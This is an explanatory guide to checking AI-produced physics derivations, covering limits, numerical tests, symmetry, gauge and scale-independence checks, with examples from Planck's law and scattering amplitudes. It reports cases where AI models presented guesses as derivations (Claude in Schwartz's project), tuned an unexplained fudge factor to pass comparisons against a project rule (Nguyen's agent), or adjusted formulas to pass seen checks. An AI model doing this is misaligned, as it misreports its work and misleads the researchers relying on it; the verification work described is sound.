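If the formula fails, the verifier will usually tell the model which limit it failed and ask for a correction. The model can then adjust the formula until it passes that limit, so the corrected formula needs to be tested on a limit the model has not seen. This is one reason *DualityCert* makes its final test stricter than the earlier checks whose results the model sees. A verifier who expects several rounds of correction should hold back several limits and draw new random points each time.

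## Formulas that are right in every limit and wrong in between

A formula can pass every limiting-case check, coefficients included, and still be far off in the middle of its range. For the falling body with s = bt/m, the correct speed is

v = (mg/b)(1 − e^(−s)).

Suppose a model writes tanh(s) in place of 1 − e^(−s). The units still match. When s is small, tanh(s) is close to s, so the speed is close to gt, as in free fall. When s is large, tanh(s) is close to 1, so the speed is close to mg/b. But at s = 1 the body should have reached 0.632 of its final speed, and the tanh formula gives 0.762. The error is largest near s = 0.88, where it is about 21%.

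A model could easily arrive at tanh, because it is the right answer to a similar problem. If the drag grows with the square of the speed, and the final speed is the same, the body's speed is exactly (mg/b) tanh(s). Liu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers in their test and found that the stronger models usually applied the right physics but sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for. Such a result often has the right limits, because similar problems tend to share them. Under either law of drag, for example, a body dropped from rest begins in free fall and approaches a steady speed.

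### A false law of thermal radiation

The radiation inside a hot oven is a mixture of vibrations, or modes, of many frequencies. At temperature T, a mode of frequency ν has an average energy of kT times a factor that depends only on x = hν/(kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and h is Planck's constant. The true factor, which Max Planck found in 1900, is

x/(e^x − 1).

*Steps to the Planck Function* gives its two limits. At low frequencies the factor goes to 1, which is Rayleigh's formula, and at high frequencies it becomes xe^(−x), which is Wien's. Now take the false factor

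(1 + x)e^(−x).

This also goes to 1 when x is small. When x is large, the 1 in the bracket is negligible, which leaves xe^(−x). The false factor therefore has the correct leading term in both limits.

| x | True factor | False factor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 26% |
| 1.8 | 0.356 | 0.463 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.000454 | 0.000499 | 10% |

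The error is greatest near x = 1.8. It fades slowly towards high frequencies and is still 1% at x = 100.

### Why the limits leave so much open

Adding Axe^(−2x) to the true factor gives a different false factor for every nonzero number A. Both limits stay the same, because the extra term vanishes when x is small and shrinks much faster than xe^(−x) when x is large. The degree of polynomials limits how often two different ones can agree, but no such bound applies here, so infinitely many formulas fit any finite number of leading-order limits. Limits can be enough if the answer must come from a short list of candidates, but a model's derivation seldom comes with such a list.

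Knowing more terms at each end does not solve the problem. Honda (2014), in *On Perturbation theory improved by Strong coupling expansion*, considers the common situation where physicists can expand a quantity in powers when an interaction's strength g is very small or very large, but not in between. Adding a multiple of e^(−g−1/g) to a formula changes neither expansion, so even knowing every term of both series would not reveal the error. Near zero this term shrinks faster than any power of g, and at large g faster than any power of 1/g.

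Honda also compared several such formulas on an integral whose exact value is known. Two of them matched the same terms at both ends, yet one was wrong by up to 1.9% and the other by at most 0.09%. Another formula matched fewer terms but was more accurate than the worse of those two. A simple, smooth formula can therefore be close to the exact value, but checking its limits does not show how close. Honda proposed choosing the formula that best follows the two expansions in the ranges where they are still accurate. This rule worked in several examples, but *Prescription for choosing an interpolating function* (2014) constructs a set of formulas for which a rule of this kind picks the wrong one.

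### Four tests that expose the false factor

| Test | True factor | False factor | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correction at small x | −1/2 | 0 | a separate argument for the correction |
| Total energy, as the integral of x² times the factor | π⁴/15 ≈ 6.49 | 8 | one integral and a measured constant |
| Value at x = 1.8 | 0.356 | 0.463 | an independent numerical calculation |
| Average number of quanta at x = ln 2 | 1 | 1.22 | finding a point that one can solve by hand |

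The first test compares the two formulas at the next order in x. For small x the true factor is 1 − x/2, while the false one is 1 − x²/2, which has no term linear in x. The verifier needs to confirm the coefficient −1/2 without using the formula, and a short argument does this. In classical physics a mode can have any energy, and the average is kT. In quantum theory it can hold only a whole number of quanta, each of energy hν, and rounding every classical energy down to the nearest multiple of hν gives the right probabilities. If hν is small compared with kT, rounding down removes ½hν on average, so the average energy is kT − ½hν, or kT(1 − x/2).

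The verifier also has to know whether the formula includes the zero-point energy, the ½hν that a mode keeps even at absolute zero. Planck's factor omits this energy. If a model includes it, the correct coefficient is 0 instead of −1/2.

The same test works for the falling body. Drag proportional to the speed reduces the speed by bgt²/(2m) early in the fall, as calculated earlier. The tanh formula has no t² term, because drag that grows with the square of the speed is much weaker at the start.

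The total energy is a good test when someone has measured it. The number of modes grows as ν², so the total is proportional to the integral of x² times the factor. The false factor makes this integral 23% too large. It would put the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which gives the power that a perfectly black surface radiates per unit area, at 6.99 × 10⁻⁸ W/(m²·K⁴) instead of the measured 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The verifier has to compare the constant's value, because any factor that depends only on x makes the total grow as T⁴ if the integral is finite.

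A short program can compute a value between the limits by adding up the energies 0, hν, 2hν and so on, weighted by their relative probabilities 1, e^(−x), e^(−2x) and so on, and dividing by the sum of the weights. At x = 1.8, ten levels are enough to get 0.356.

At x = ln 2, or about 0.693, you can calculate the average number of quanta without a program. Each level is half as likely as the one below it, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the average is exactly 1. Many problems have no such point, and finding one takes some insight.

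The numerical value is the hardest of these tests to pass by accident. Adding x²e^(−2x)(1 − 0.4x) to the true factor leaves both limits, the first correction of −1/2 and the total energy unchanged. The total energy stays the same because the added term is positive below x = 2.5 and negative above it, and the two contributions cancel. At x = 1, however, the result is 14% too high. A numerical check at a single intermediate point would show exact agreement only at x = 2.5.

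### Numerical tests in research

Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, used tests of this kind to filter formulas proposed by Google's Gemini Deep Think. The formulas were for an integral that gives the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical thin strands of energy left over from the early universe. Earlier attempts had produced approximations for one limit and partial solutions for some cases. A program compared each proposed formula with a high-precision numerical value of the integral at random parameter values, and discarded more than 80% of about 600 candidates. The search produced six different methods of solving the integral.

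The filter could reject a correct formula and pass a wrong one. Some candidates failed because they subtracted huge, nearly equal numbers and lost all accuracy, which can happen to a correct formula. One of the six surviving methods had an error in a denominator that a larger model later found. The program tested a Python function that came with each formula, so the function may have been correct even though the written formula was wrong, but Brenner and colleagues do not give this as the cause.

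Numerical tests can also miss errors if a formula changes its form from one region to another, as |x − y| does when x overtakes y. Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026) studied such a case in *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*. They asked AI agents for a formula for how strongly waves on deep water interact, and gave them a program that calculates the exact strength for any allowed set of frequencies. A one-term formula is exact in one region. For five waves it gives β⁴ in suitable units, where β is the smaller of two particular waves' frequencies. But if β² is 10 and one of the other waves has a squared frequency of 7, (10 − 7)² must be subtracted, so the right value is 91 instead of 100.

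Of 18 runs, 15 found a correct formula for at least one region, but only four found the formula that holds in every region. All four had received a hint that different regions need different polynomials. Most of the others had noticed that their simple formula failed somewhere, but could not combine the formulas for different regions or did not test widely enough.

A formula can have a low average error and still lack a term that matters only in a region with few test points. It is better to place points on both sides of every known boundary. Zhou and colleagues took a similar approach with a new six-wave formula from a team of agents. The formula passed 140 exact tests spread over 58 regions, but they describe it as supported by tests but not proved.

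### Planck's interpolation

Planck found the correct radiation law by joining two limits. By 1900, measurements in Berlin agreed with Wien's formula at short wavelengths but not at long ones. According to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (Bonitz, Kählert and colleagues, 2026), the experimenter Heinrich Rubens visited Planck on October 7 of that year and showed him new long-wavelength results, which fitted an average energy proportional to the temperature.

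Planck did not join the two formulas for the energy. Instead, he worked with a quantity R, defined by 1/R = d²S/dU², where U is the average energy of a mode and S is its entropy. Wien's formula makes R proportional to U, and the long-wavelength results make it proportional to U². Planck added the two terms. With modern constants, the calculation is short:

1. The sum is R = −(hνU + U²)/k.
2. Since dS/dU = 1/T, this means that d(1/T)/dU = −k/(hνU + U²).
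3. Integrating gives 1/T = (k/hν) ln(1 + hν/U), because the temperature must become infinite when U does.
4. Solving for U gives hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1), which is kT times the true factor.

Adding the energies instead can give the wrong law. *The Ultraviolet myth* (2024) notes that Rayleigh's formula of 1900 had an exponential factor, which makes the formula e^(−x) in modern constants. Adding Wien's xe^(−x) gives (1 + x)e^(−x), the false factor from above. Planck was already working with R before the long-wavelength results arrived, because it has a direct physical meaning for the irreversible exchange of energy between matter and radiation. R turned out to have simple forms in both regimes, but this could not prove that their sum was right in between.

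The measurements ruled out the false factor. Planck presented his formula on October 19, at the same session where Ferdinand Kurlbaum presented the long-wavelength data. *The invention of the quantum energy concept according to Planck* reproduces a plot of the data at 51.2 micrometres against the formulas of Wien, Rayleigh, Thiesen and Planck. At that wavelength, the false factor would have been about 7% too high at 1,500 °C and 20% too high at 200 °C, the ends of the temperature range in these experiments. The experimenters soon reported excellent agreement with Planck's formula, and later measurements at still longer wavelengths also agreed with it.

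Bonitz and colleagues point out that the Rayleigh–Jeans law dates from 1905 and the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" from 1911, both later than Planck's formula of 1900. Textbooks nevertheless often say that Planck interpolated between Wien's law and the Rayleigh–Jeans law to avoid this catastrophe. Bonitz and colleagues think that Rubens drew Planck's attention to Rayleigh's earlier formula, whereas *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026) leaves open whether Planck knew of it. Either way, Planck had data at long wavelengths, and soon had data at intermediate wavelengths too.

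Even so, Planck did not regard the formula as derived. In *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory*, Planck (1920) says that even a perfectly accurate formula would have had only limited value as a "happily chosen interpolation formula". After some weeks of hard work, he presented a derivation on December 14, 1900, in which energy comes in portions of hν. The derivation gave the constants a meaning outside the theory of radiation, and Planck used them to calculate the elementary electric charge as 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. Rutherford and Geiger later measured 4.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ by counting alpha particles, which provided a kind of support that agreement with the spectrum alone could not.

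### Interpolation formulas in everyday use

Physicists still use interpolation formulas when they have no exact result, and a good one comes with a stated error. *Accurate Correlation Energy Functional for Uniform Electron Gas from an Interpolation Ansatz* (Xie, Wu and Zhao, 2020) presents one for an idealised gas of evenly spread electrons, a model that underlies most computer calculations of molecules and materials. The formula gives the correlation energy, a part of each electron's energy that comes from electrons avoiding one another. Theory gives this energy at very high and very low density, and simulations supply values in between.

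The W20 formula joins the two limits without fitting any parameter to simulations. It expresses density through r_s, a measure of the spacing between electrons. For r_s between 0.5 and 20, W20 agrees with PW92, a widely used formula fitted to simulations, to within 0.01 electronvolts (eV) on average. At r_s = 5 in an unpolarised gas, W20 gives −0.772 eV and simulation gives −0.774 eV. The largest gap in the comparison with simulations is 0.032 eV, or about 4%, at r_s = 1 in a fully polarised gas, where the simulation may be less reliable.

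W20 contains two round numbers, 100 and 10, that neither limit determines, so changing them would alter the formula only between the limits. Xie and colleagues say this, and add that fitting the numbers to the simulations would improve the formula slightly. They also report that small differences can add up, with W20 and PW92 giving total correlation energies that differ by 0.6 to 1 eV for three molecules.

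Interpolation works badly if something abrupt happens between the limits. Honda's smooth formulas could not reproduce the specific heat of a simple model of a magnet near its phase transition, where the true value becomes infinite. In such a case, a formula can be right in both the high-temperature and low-temperature limits and still miss the transition.

### Interpolations presented as derivations

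A model can reasonably offer a formula that joins two known limits if it says that is what the formula does, but it is misleading to present such a formula as the result of a calculation. Strong models often have no need to do this. GPT-6-Astra got 98% of the final answers right on the 50 unpublished research problems in *TheoPhysEval*. The risk should be greater on problems where both limits are textbook results but the calculation between them is long or nobody has managed it.

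One reason to suspect a formula is that its derivation assumes the limits instead of producing them. In a real derivation of Planck's law from quanta, the limits 1 and xe^(−x) appear only at the end, when one expands the answer. If the model writes early on that the result "must reduce to" these expressions and then picks a function that does, the limiting-case checks add no evidence.

Another is a missing calculation at the point where the general formula first appears. Schwartz found that Claude's draft contained "guesses that it pretended to derive". The paper's central factorization formula was wrong because Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system, much like the tanh in the falling-body problem. The formula looked natural enough that Schwartz did not spot the error right away. Schwartz's standing instructions to Claude banned phrases such as "this becomes" and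 "for consistency" as substitutes for a step, and required it to show the calculation or admit that it did not know.

Unexplained numbers are also worth questioning. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes supervising Claude models as they wrote software to predict how galaxies cluster. Two of the nine outputs disagreed with an established program by 1–2%. The agent multiplied one term by a factor α, tried values between 0 and 1, and settled on 0.27, which brought all nine within 1%. The project had a written rule against fudge factors, but the agent treated α as a free parameter of an existing formula.

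Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from the established program, but it came from neither. Setting α to 0 pushed some errors back above 1%, a sign that it was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The fault was that the formula damped certain ripples equally in all directions, when the damping should depend on direction. Correcting this took three lines of code and no adjustable number. α's value of 0.27 had been tuned to one set of cosmological parameters, and Nguyen expected it to give wrong predictions for any other.

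If the formula is supposed to solve a known equation, the verifier can determine whether it does by substituting it into that equation. For the falling body, Newton's law requires the acceleration to be g − bv/m. At s = 1, the tanh formula gives an acceleration of 0.42g, but Newton's law gives only 0.24g at the speed the formula predicts.

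## Checking symmetry and gauge invariance

To run a symmetry check, the verifier compares the formula with itself before and after a change such as swapping two particles:

1. Apply the change to every input, including outside fields and fixed directions.
2. Work out how the result should respond. It may stay the same, change sign or rotate.
3. Evaluate the formula again and compare.

### Symmetries that need no field theory

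Each wrong formula below has the right units.

| Symmetry | Change to make | Wrong formula | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | swap two identical particles | scattering rate proportional to 1/sin⁴(θ/2) for identical nuclei | nine times larger at 60° than at 120° |
| Mirror reflection | reverse positions, velocities and forces, but not magnetic fields | magnetic force of size qvB that points along the field B | the force does not reverse |
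| Rotation | turn everything by the same angle | kinetic energy ½m(v_x² + v_y²) | zero for motion along z |
| Time reversal | reverse velocities and magnetic fields | a planet's acceleration with an extra term −γv | the extra term changes sign, but an acceleration should not |
| Change of frame | add the same velocity to every velocity | heat from two bodies that collide head-on and stick, m₁m₂(v₁² + v₂²)/[2(m₁ + m₂)] | the heat depends on the observer's speed |

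In the first row, two identical nuclei approach each other at equal speeds. If one leaves at an angle θ, the other leaves at 180° − θ. A detector cannot distinguish them, so the rate must be the same at both angles. The formula 1/sin⁴(θ/2), Rutherford's result for two different particles, fails this exchange test. Adding 1/cos⁴(θ/2) makes it symmetric, but it still lacks the interference term that quantum mechanics requires. For spinless nuclei, that term doubles the rate at 90°. The term is also symmetric, so the exchange test cannot show that it is missing.

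The mirror test in the table reverses all three directions, which amounts to a reflection followed by a half-turn. A magnetic field keeps its direction because circulating currents produce it, and reversing both a charge's position and its velocity doesn't change which way it circulates.

The correct heat in the last row contains (v₁ − v₂)² instead of v₁² + v₂². The two agree when the second body is at rest, so a verifier who tried only that familiar case would accept the wrong formula. Near the speed of light, the verifier has to change frames with the Lorentz transformation instead of adding velocities.

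These tests apply only where the symmetry holds. The equation for the falling body with drag fails time reversal, as it should, because drag turns motion into heat. The weak nuclear force breaks mirror symmetry, and quantum effects break some symmetries of classical theories.

Mirror symmetry can also expose a sign error in particle physics. *Agentic Diagrammatica* works out how fast a spinless particle of mass M decays into a fermion, such as an electron, and its antiparticle. If β is the speed of the two products as a fraction of the speed of light, the rate is

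(M/8π)(g_S²β³ + g_P²β).

The coupling g_S applies if the decaying particle is unchanged by reflection, and g_P if it changes sign. The paper counts about 15 places in this short calculation where a model that writes its own code has to pick the right sign, factor or function. One is the sign of the mass in the sum over the antiparticle's spins. Getting it wrong swaps β³ and β. The units and the limit of very light products, where β = 1, are still correct. But a fermion and its antiparticle with no orbital motion change sign under reflection, so a particle that does not change sign can only produce them with orbital motion. This suppresses the rate at low speeds, so β³ must belong to g_S.

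### What gauge invariance requires

Physicists calculate electric and magnetic fields from potentials, such as voltage. Raising every voltage in a circuit by 100 volts changes no current, because only voltage differences matter. The full electromagnetic potential can be changed in more ways than this without affecting the fields. The fields stay the same when the slopes of any function of position and time are added to the potential. Gauge invariance means that no physical prediction may depend on the function chosen.

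For a photon, this freedom takes a simple form. Its momentum k is a list of four numbers, the energy and the three components of ordinary momentum. Its polarization vector ε, also four numbers, gives the direction of the potential in the light wave. The slopes of a wave are proportional to k, so a gauge change replaces ε with ε + ck, where c is any number. Each term of the amplitude M contains ε exactly once, and therefore

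M(ε + ck) = M(ε) + cM(k).

The prediction stays the same for every c only if M(k) = 0. The verifier can test this by replacing the photon's polarization vector with its momentum and checking that the result is zero. Physicists call this condition a Ward identity.

### Light scattering off a charged particle

Suppose that a spinless particle with charge e, mass m and momentum p absorbs a photon (k, ε) and emits another (k′, ε′), which leaves the particle with momentum p′. In natural units, and up to a conventional sign, the amplitude is e² times

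(2p + k)·ε (2p′ + k′)·ε′\*/[(p + k)² − m²] + (2p − k′)·ε′\* (2p′ − k)·ε/[(p − k′)² − m²] − 2ε·ε′\*.

The dot stands for the product of the energies minus the products of the other three components. With this rule, k·k = 0 for a photon and p·p = m² for the particle. The asterisk marks a complex conjugate, which makes no difference if the polarization vectors are real.

Each term comes from one Feynman diagram, a drawing of one way the process can happen. In the first, the particle absorbs the old photon and then emits the new one. In the second, it emits first. In the third, it does both at a single point. Now replace ε with k:

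1. In the first term, (2p + k)·k equals (p + k)² − m². This cancels the denominator and leaves (2p′ + k′)·ε′\*.
2. In the second, (2p′ − k)·k equals m² − (p′ − k)². Since p′ − k = p − k′, this is minus the denominator, and −(2p − k′)·ε′\* remains.
3. The two add up to 2(p′ − p + k′)·ε′\*. Momentum conservation, p + k = p′ + k′, turns this into 2k·ε′\*.
4. The third term is now −2k·ε′\*, so the total is zero.

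To see how much this fixes, multiply the three terms by numbers A, B and C. For a physical photon k′·ε′\* = 0, and the same steps then leave

2(A − B) p·ε′\* + 2(A − C) k·ε′\*.

This vanishes for all momenta only if A = B = C. The test therefore fixes the coefficient 2 in the last term and catches a missing diagram or a wrong relative sign.

A whole-number example shows the same thing. The values p = (3, 1, 0, 1), k = (3, 1, 2, 2), p′ = (4, 2, 2, 1) and k′ = (2, 0, 0, 2) conserve momentum and give m² = 7. With ε = k and ε′ = (0, 1, 1, 0), whose length does not matter here, the three terms are −8, 2 and 6, which sum to zero.

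| Version of the formula | Sum with ε = k |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| Third term missing | −6 |
| Coefficient 1 instead of 2 in the third term | −3 |
| Third term with a plus sign | −12 |
| Second diagram missing | −2 |
| Second diagram with the wrong sign | −4 |
| Everything multiplied by 2 | 0 |
| Extra term (k·k′)(ε·ε′\*) − (k·ε′\*)(k′·ε) added | 0 |

### What the test misses

The last two rows are wrong but pass the test. It cannot detect a wrong overall factor, because twice zero is still zero. Strong models make such mistakes. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Kimi-K3 derived a conserved charge correctly, then multiplied the result by e to match a normalization the problem had not asked for. A limiting case can reveal the error in the scattering amplitude. At low photon energy, the formula must give the classical Thomson result for light scattering off a free charge, and doubling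 the amplitude would make the scattering rate four times too large.

The extra term in the last row is gauge invariant by itself, whatever number multiplies it, because it is built from the photons' electric and magnetic fields, which a gauge change does not affect. With a factor of 1/m², it has the right units. It also passes the Thomson limit check, because it contains both photon momenta and becomes negligible at low energy. Such a term can be physically correct for a particle that an electric field can stretch, such as a pion, which consists of quarks. In a derivation for a pointlike particle it is an error, and the verifier has to find it at higher energies or by checking where each term came from.

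Many different terms are gauge invariant. *fieldsmith* (2026), a program for checking derivations in field theory, includes examples that add terms to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. One term gives empty space a refractive index, and another makes the energy of a point charge finite. Both are gauge invariant, so a verifier could not tell from the gauge test alone which theory a model had used.

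### Running the test on random numbers

Research amplitudes can fill pages, and nobody would cancel their terms by hand. The verifier can evaluate them at random momenta instead. The momenta have to conserve energy and momentum and belong to particles of the right mass, or a correct formula will fail. For the example above:

1. Draw p at random, with its energy large enough that p·p is positive, and set m² = p·p.
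2. Draw two fractions u and v and set k = (1 + u² + v², 2u, 2v, 1 − u² − v²), which always satisfies k·k = 0. Make a second vector n the same way from new fractions.
3. Set k′ = n(p·k)/[n·(p + k)] and p′ = p + k − k′. The outgoing particle then has the right mass automatically.
4. Draw any vector w and set ε′ = w − p(w·k′)/(p·k′), so that k′·ε′ = 0.
5. Put ε = k into the formula, add up the terms, and divide the sum by the largest of them.
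6. Repeat with new numbers, and then test the other photon by replacing ε′\* with k′.

A correct formula gives exactly zero with exact fractions. In ordinary computer arithmetic it gives about 10⁻¹⁵, or more if the terms nearly cancel for other reasons. The verifier should therefore ask for the residual as well as the verdict. Zhou and colleagues told their agents to report the residuals whenever they verified a result. As with the script for the gas, the test should fail if the verifier changes the 2 to a 3.

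As with limiting cases, convenient values can hide errors. Textbooks often describe this process with the particle initially at rest and with polarization vectors that have no time component, which makes p·ε′ = 0. The table shows that omitting the second diagram leaves a remainder of 2p·ε′, so the check would miss this error in that frame. If ε′ is also perpendicular to k, then k·ε′ = 0, and the check would miss all five errors it caught in the table. At random momenta, the amplitude is a ratio of polynomials in the numbers drawn, so the earlier bound on the chance of missing an error applies.

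*FeynFacet* (Kang, Vogelsang and Zhang, 2026) reports tests of this kind on calculations whose programs were written by AI agents using GPT and Claude models. The calculations concern gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Unlike photons, gluons interact with one another, so replacing one gluon's polarization with its momentum gives zero only if the other gluons have physical polarizations.

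Kang and colleagues used a second version of the test for some of their results. The sum over a gluon's physical polarizations contains an arbitrary reference vector r, and the final probability must not depend on it. They compared different choices of r at three sets of exact fractions, and the results agreed. A common shortcut replaces the sum with a simpler expression without r. If the shortcut were used for all three gluons in one of these processes, it would include unphysical states unless something else compensated for them, and the verifier would have no r to vary.

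They also swapped two unobserved gluons in the final state, which must not change the probability. Because the gluons are identical, the total needs a factor of 1/2 to avoid counting each outcome twice. They checked for this factor separately, because the swap test cannot detect whether it is missing.

### Independence of the gauge-fixing parameter

Before calculating, physicists usually fix the gauge, which means removing the freedom in the potential by choosing one version of it. The answer must not depend on the choice. *An Algebraic Proof of Gauge-Fixing Independence* (2026) illustrates gauge fixing with a plane on which rotations about the origin change nothing. To add up a function f(r) over the plane, one can take a single point from each circle around the origin and weight it by the circumference, 2πr.

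The points can lie along a straight ray or along a spiral whose tightness is set by a number a. The total must not depend on a. If someone measured the steps along the spiral instead of outwards from the centre, the total would change with a, so varying a would reveal the mistake. The test would miss the mistake of using πr for the circumference, because the total would be half the correct value for every a.

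In electromagnetism and the theory of the strong force, the corresponding number is often written ξ. It appears in the factor for a photon or gluon travelling between two points inside a diagram, in a term that puts the particle's momentum at both ends. For photons, this term drops out of a correct prediction for the same reason that M(k) vanishes, so the test extends the Ward identity to particles inside the diagram. It can reveal a missing diagram or an inconsistent rule for evaluating one.

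Setting ξ = 1 makes the formulas shortest, and a model may do this without comment. Nobody can then test the result by varying ξ, just as nobody can check units that the model has set to 1. A verifier who wants this test has to ask for a general ξ at the start.

The absence of ξ from a result is sometimes only weak evidence that the result is correct. When two charged particles exchange a single photon, the ξ term vanishes separately at each end, whatever the coupling strength there.

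Correct intermediate results can also depend on ξ. In *Towards gauge independence in asymptotically safe quantum gravity* (2026), the one-loop result for gravity, which is the first quantum correction, is free of gauge parameters only when the fields obey their equations of motion. The verifier therefore has to know which quantity should be gauge-independent.

*Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) gives the clearest record of this test on a model's work. Claude models calculated how the strong force modifies certain weak decays. Such calculations produce infinities, which physicists handle by working in slightly more or fewer than four dimensions. The infinities then appear as poles, terms proportional to 1/ε, where ε measures the departure from four. In this calculation the amplitudes may depend on the gauge parameter ξ, but the poles must not once a known factor for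 the quarks is removed.

Lundstrum kept ξ as a symbol and applied four checks to the first calculation, which had 12 diagrams:

- The known ξ-dependent pole had to appear in every amplitude.
- Terms that contained the external momenta had to have no pole.
- The poles that remained after removing the quark factor had to be independent of ξ.
- The values of the poles had to match published ones.

Each of these checks revealed problems. Claude had used four-dimensional algebra in some places and the general version in others, treated one mathematical object differently from step to step, and rearranged some expressions too early. Each step could look reasonable by itself, and Lundstrum reports that ordinary algebra mistakes were rare. After the corrections, the results matched those of a collaborator who had done the same calculation without Claude, and they did so at the first comparison. This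 was one project, and Lundstrum does not say how many errors each check found.

### Independence of the renormalization scale

Removing infinities introduces another arbitrary number, the renormalization scale μ. *New Observables for Resonant and Non-Resonant New Physics Searches at Colliders* (2026) explains that μ arises because one has to choose an energy at which to define the couplings. Logarithms of μ then appear in the formulas. The underlying theory does not contain μ, so the coupling has to change with μ to compensate for the logarithms.

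Take a quantity R measured at energy Q, calculated to second order in a coupling a:

R = a + a²[b ln(μ²/Q²) + c].

For the strong force with five kinds of quark, b is about 0.61, and the coupling falls as μ rises, at a rate of ba² per unit of ln μ². Raising μ lowers the first term and raises the logarithmic term, and these changes cancel at order a². Only the next order of the calculation could remove the remaining change, which is of order a³.

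Because of this remainder, the verifier should check how quickly the change in R shrinks as the coupling gets smaller, rather than expect R to stay exactly the same. The table shows how R changes when μ goes from Q to 2Q, with c = 1.

| Coupling at μ = Q | Correct formula | Logarithm with half the right coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0021 | −0.0057 |
| 0.01 | −0.0000024 | −0.000044 |

When the coupling falls by a factor of 10, the change in the correct formula falls by a factor of about 900, close to the 1,000 expected for a³. The change in the faulty formula falls by a factor of about 130, close to the 100 expected for a². If only the larger coupling were checked, both changes might look small enough to accept.

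The test does not check the value of c. If the model had found c = 2 instead of 1, the change would still shrink like a³. *Gauge-parameter cancellation and finite form factors in one-loop quark scattering* (2026) states this limit for its own scale check, which "does not evaluate the scale-independent parts" of the functions involved. Similarly, the renormalization-group check in Schwartz's project missed a stray log(4π) because that number does not vary with μ.

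In a second calculation, with two-loop diagrams, Lundstrum used scale independence to predict the strongest poles, those proportional to 1/ε², from the one-loop results, and the calculated poles all matched. The one-loop results do not fully determine the weaker 1/ε poles, so Lundstrum compared those with published values. The finite parts needed other checks, one of which, counting powers of the charm quark's mass, showed that Claude had written this mass in two different ways in different sets of diagrams.

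Kang and colleagues used several arbitrary scales in their calculation. For example, one separates the collision from the structure of the incoming proton, and another separates it from the formation of the outgoing particles. They checked that the dependence on each scale cancels between the two parts it separates. Testing the scales one at a time is stricter than setting them all equal, because errors in two of them could offset each other when they are equal.

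*Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026) proposes building checks like these into future AI agents for lattice gauge theory, which simulates the strong force on a grid of points.

### Testing a formula that a model guessed

Symmetry tests are also useful when a formula has no derivation yet. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) studies a type of gluon scattering that physicists often presumed impossible. For one special arrangement of the momenta, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved it, and the researchers confirmed it by hand with a method equivalent to adding all the Feynman diagrams.

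They also tested it against several symmetries, none of which is obvious from looking at the formula. Their amplitude for four gluons is short enough to show how this works:

A(1,2,3,4) = ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄).

Each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons, and changes sign when you swap the gluons, so s₂₁ = −s₁₂.

The first test is cyclicity. Only the cyclic order of the gluons matters, so renaming 1, 2, 3, 4 as 2, 3, 4, 1 must leave the amplitude unchanged. The renaming swaps the two products, so their sum stays the same. If there were a minus sign between the products, the amplitude would change sign and fail the test.

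The second test moves gluon 1 through every position among the other three. The sum of the amplitudes must vanish:

A(1,2,3,4) + A(1,3,4,2) + A(1,4,2,3) = 0.

Writing out the three amplitudes gives six products, which cancel in pairs. For example, s₁₂s₃₄ from the first cancels s₃₄s₂₁ from the second.

The formula would pass both tests even without the ½, but a limiting case checks that factor. As the energy of gluon 4 goes to zero, a theorem by Steven Weinberg requires the amplitude to become ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁) times the amplitude for the other three gluons, which is s₁₂. Momentum conservation makes s₂₃ equal to s₁₂ in that limit, so the formula gives the required result. Without the ½, it would give twice the required value.

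## When a correct derivation fails a check

Suppose 90 of every 100 derivations are correct, and a verifier's checks flag half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. About ten derivations then fail the checks, and almost half of those are correct. These rates are illustrative, but as models improve, correct derivations make up a growing share of the failures.

If the verifier passes a false alarm straight to the model, the model may change a correct formula until it passes. It is safer to look for the cause first, in this order:

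1. The check. Repeat the substitution, and run the same test on a formula that is certainly right. Find out where the expected result came from.
2. Conventions. Compare how the derivation and the reference define each symbol, including units, signs and normalization.
3. The regime. Ask whether the formula and the expected result both claim to hold at the value tested.
4. The derivation. Look for the first line that fails.

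The first three steps usually take minutes and don't require reading the algebra, but each has to end in a calculation. A difference in conventions explains a failure only if converting from one to the other removes the whole discrepancy. If a factor of 2 is left over, it still needs an explanation.

Ansari and colleagues describe an answer that a grader marked wrong because of two harmless differences from the reference. The question asked for the force between the ends of a thermally isolated chain of n links of length ℓ when the ends are a small distance x apart. With E₀ for the chain's kinetic energy at x = 0, GPT-5.6-Sol answered −(3E₀x/n²ℓ²) exp(3x²/2n²ℓ²), while the reference was 3E₀x/(nℓ)². The minus sign follows a convention in which a force pulling the ends together is negative. Apart from that sign, the two answers agree for small x, as the question specified, because the exponential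 approaches 1.

### Unit systems and logarithms

de Rham, Deskins and colleagues (2016), in *Graviton Mass Bounds*, review what is known about the mass of the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity. They use natural units, in which the range of a force carried by a particle of mass m is 1/m. A verifier who works in kilograms and metres would reject this, because an inverse mass is not a length. Multiplying by ħ/c turns it into ħ/(mc), which is one. If a model had written 1/m² for the range, no powers of ħ and c would repair the units, and the failure would be real.

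In electromagnetism, the usual problem is a factor of 4π that depends on the unit system. The force between two charges is q₁q₂/r² in Gaussian units and q₁q₂/(4πε₀r²) in SI units, where the constant ε₀ has units. A Gaussian formula therefore fails a unit check that has charge in coulombs. Particle physicists mostly use a third system, Heaviside–Lorentz, in which the force is q₁q₂/(4πr²). Charges in this system have the same dimensions as in Gaussian units but different numerical values, so unit checks can't distinguish the two systems.

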